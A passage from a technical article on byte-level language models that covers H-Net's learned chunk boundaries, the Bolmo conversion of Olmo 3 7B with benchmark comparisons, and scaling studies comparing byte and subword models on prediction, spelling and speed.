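2. A router compares each vector with the one before it. It multiplies them by two learned matrices, $q_t = W_q\hat{x}_t$ and $k_{t-1} = W_k\hat{x}_{t-1}$, and computes

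$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{q_t \cdot k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t\rVert\,\lVert k_{t-1}\rVert}\right).$$

3. If $p_t$ is at least 0.5, a new chunk starts at position $t$. The model keeps the vectors at these positions and drops the rest.
4. The main network, usually a transformer with most of the model's parameters, processes the shortened sequence.
5. The model copies each resulting vector to every position up to the next boundary and adds back information from the encoder about the individual bytes.
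6. A small decoder uses these vectors to predict the next byte.

The third step is hard to train. A boundary is either there or not, so a small change in $p_t$ usually changes nothing, and there is no gradient to learn from. H-Net gets around this by blending each chunk's vector with the result for the chunk before. If $z_n$ is the main network's vector for chunk $n$, the model passes on

$$m_n = m_{n-1} + r_n\,(z_n - m_{n-1}),$$

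where $r_n$ is the router's value at the start of that chunk. An uncertain boundary then has less effect than a certain one, and training can adjust it gradually. A further term in the loss keeps the average chunk length close to a target, because otherwise the model could put a boundary at every byte or at almost none.

Unlike a tokenizer, H-Net can divide the same word differently in different sentences. Hwang and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens' worth of educational web text and compared it with ordinary transformers of 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using the same text and amount of computation. The version described above did at least as well as the ordinary transformers. Its chunks averaged 4.7 to 4.8 bytes, close to the 4.6 bytes of a GPT-2 token, although nobody had given it word boundaries. A version that groups the chunks a second time matched the test results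 of an ordinary transformer twice its size. The advantage was larger where standard tokenizers work less well, such as in Chinese, where accuracy on a reasoning test rose from 59.9% to 66.3%.

According to *SOMBRERO* (2026), the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) places boundaries based on how uncertain a separate small model is about the next byte. FlexiTokens learns boundaries that can change during fine-tuning, which could help in a field with its own technical terms.

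### Converting an existing model to bytes

Training a competitive byte-level model from scratch is expensive, so in *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B, an open subword model that had already been trained. They replaced its embedding and output layers with small networks that read and write bytes. They first trained these networks to imitate the original model, using 9.8 billion tokens of text, and then trained the whole model on another 39.3 billion, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

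Bolmo deals with a weakness in designs such as H-Net. A tokenizer can use the letters that follow when it decides where to divide a word. It could put a boundary after "flower" in "flowerbed" but not in "flowers". H-Net has to decide from the text so far, and may not discover the boundary until it reaches the "b". When Bolmo reads a prompt, its router looks one byte ahead, which is enough to match more than 99% of the original tokenizer's boundaries. (When it writes, it predicts the boundaries along with the bytes.)

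| Test | Bolmo 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and changing letters (CUTE) | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| Code | 40.7 | 39.5 |
| Mathematics | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| Multiple choice, science and medicine | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 75.8 | 77.7 |
| Quiz questions (Jeopardy) | 56.8 | 60.3 |

The large gain in spelling comes partly from the training data, in which Minixhofer and colleagues included 75 million tokens of similar spelling exercises. When they trained Olmo 3 further on the same data, it still did worse than Bolmo, so bytes do seem to make spelling easier to learn. But three byte-level models that other groups had trained from scratch scored only 50.8 to 54.2 on CUTE, below the ordinary Olmo 3.

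Most of the losses on other tests seem to come from the extra training rather than the change to bytes. Bolmo was also slower, generating about 125 bytes per second compared with 150 for Olmo 3. It became faster than Olmo 3 when its chunks averaged about 6.6 bytes or more, but longer chunks lowered its scores.

Because Bolmo learned to copy the original tokenizer's boundaries, it reproduces many of the bad ones. If a tokenizer splits "encodings" into enc + odings, a model converted this way will tend to group the bytes the same way. It can still use the letters inside each chunk, which a model with ordinary tokens doesn't receive.

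### What the extra computation buys

Models trained from scratch give a clearer comparison. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained subword models and byte models with no built-in grouping of bytes, ranging from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. The byte models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but always worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation.

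Much of the byte models' advantage seems to come from doing more computation on each word. When Wang and colleagues passed the text through the layers of a subword model four times instead of once, most of the gap in prediction disappeared. The main comparison also favoured the byte models, because only they used two training techniques that improved subword models too.

The byte models were much better at spelling, however. On CUTE, they scored 99.2% at 200 million parameters and 99.9% at 3 billion, while the subword models rose only from 69.9% to 80.8%. (These figures aren't comparable with Bolmo's. Even the smallest subword model here did far better than Olmo 3 7B, so the test conditions must have differed.) The byte models were also better at reading text in images, with the largest scoring 42.4% on OCRBench compared with 34.7% for the subword model.

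The byte models formed their own larger units. When a model with 1 billion parameters copied a string of words without spaces, the attention in its middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the words. Wang and colleagues averaged the vectors within short groups of bytes, so that 7 of the model's 28 layers worked on a sequence about a quarter as long. The model's test results hardly changed, even without retraining, but the same averaging made a subword model much worse. This looks like detokenization starting from single bytes, and it suggests that a network with enough layers and training can handle ambiguous pieces without much difficulty.

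Smaller units don't make text easier to predict, though. In the 1-billion-parameter byte model, 57% of the bytes took less than 0.1 bits each to predict, but 7% took more than 4 bits. The difficult bytes were mostly near the boundaries of the model's units. When the researchers averaged these values over a subword tokenizer's tokens, the distribution closely matched that of the subword model. For a rare word, the model still has to predict the right beginning from many possibilities, whether that beginning is a fragment or a letter.

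Byte-level models can recover speed because many bytes are easy to predict. A small model can guess several bytes ahead, and the large one can check them all at once. In a simulation with a 200-million-parameter helper, the large byte model accepted an average of 9.53 bytes per check, and the large subword model accepted 2.83 tokens, or 9.52 bytes. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) instead describes a model that predicts the bytes of a whole chunk in parallel.

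Some byte-level models have also brought back part of the vocabulary. Bolmo adds the embedding of the longest subword token ending at each byte to that byte's own embedding, and Wang and colleagues gave their models extra vectors for short sequences of bytes. The benefit may be modest. When Gigant and colleagues added about 70 million parameters' worth of such vectors to a byte model with 1.7 billion parameters, its predictions improved only slightly.

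Using bytes doesn't remove the inequality between languages either, because Odia letters take more bytes than unaccented Latin ones. H-Net's result in Chinese suggests that grouping bytes can partly offset this.

There seems to be no test of how well these newer models handle rare words. Quiz questions are full of uncommon names, and Bolmo's lower score on them does not suggest a large advantage. The clearest result in favour of bytes or letters is still the small Russian experiment by Thawani and colleagues, but the subword model in that experiment had a badly suited tokenizer.
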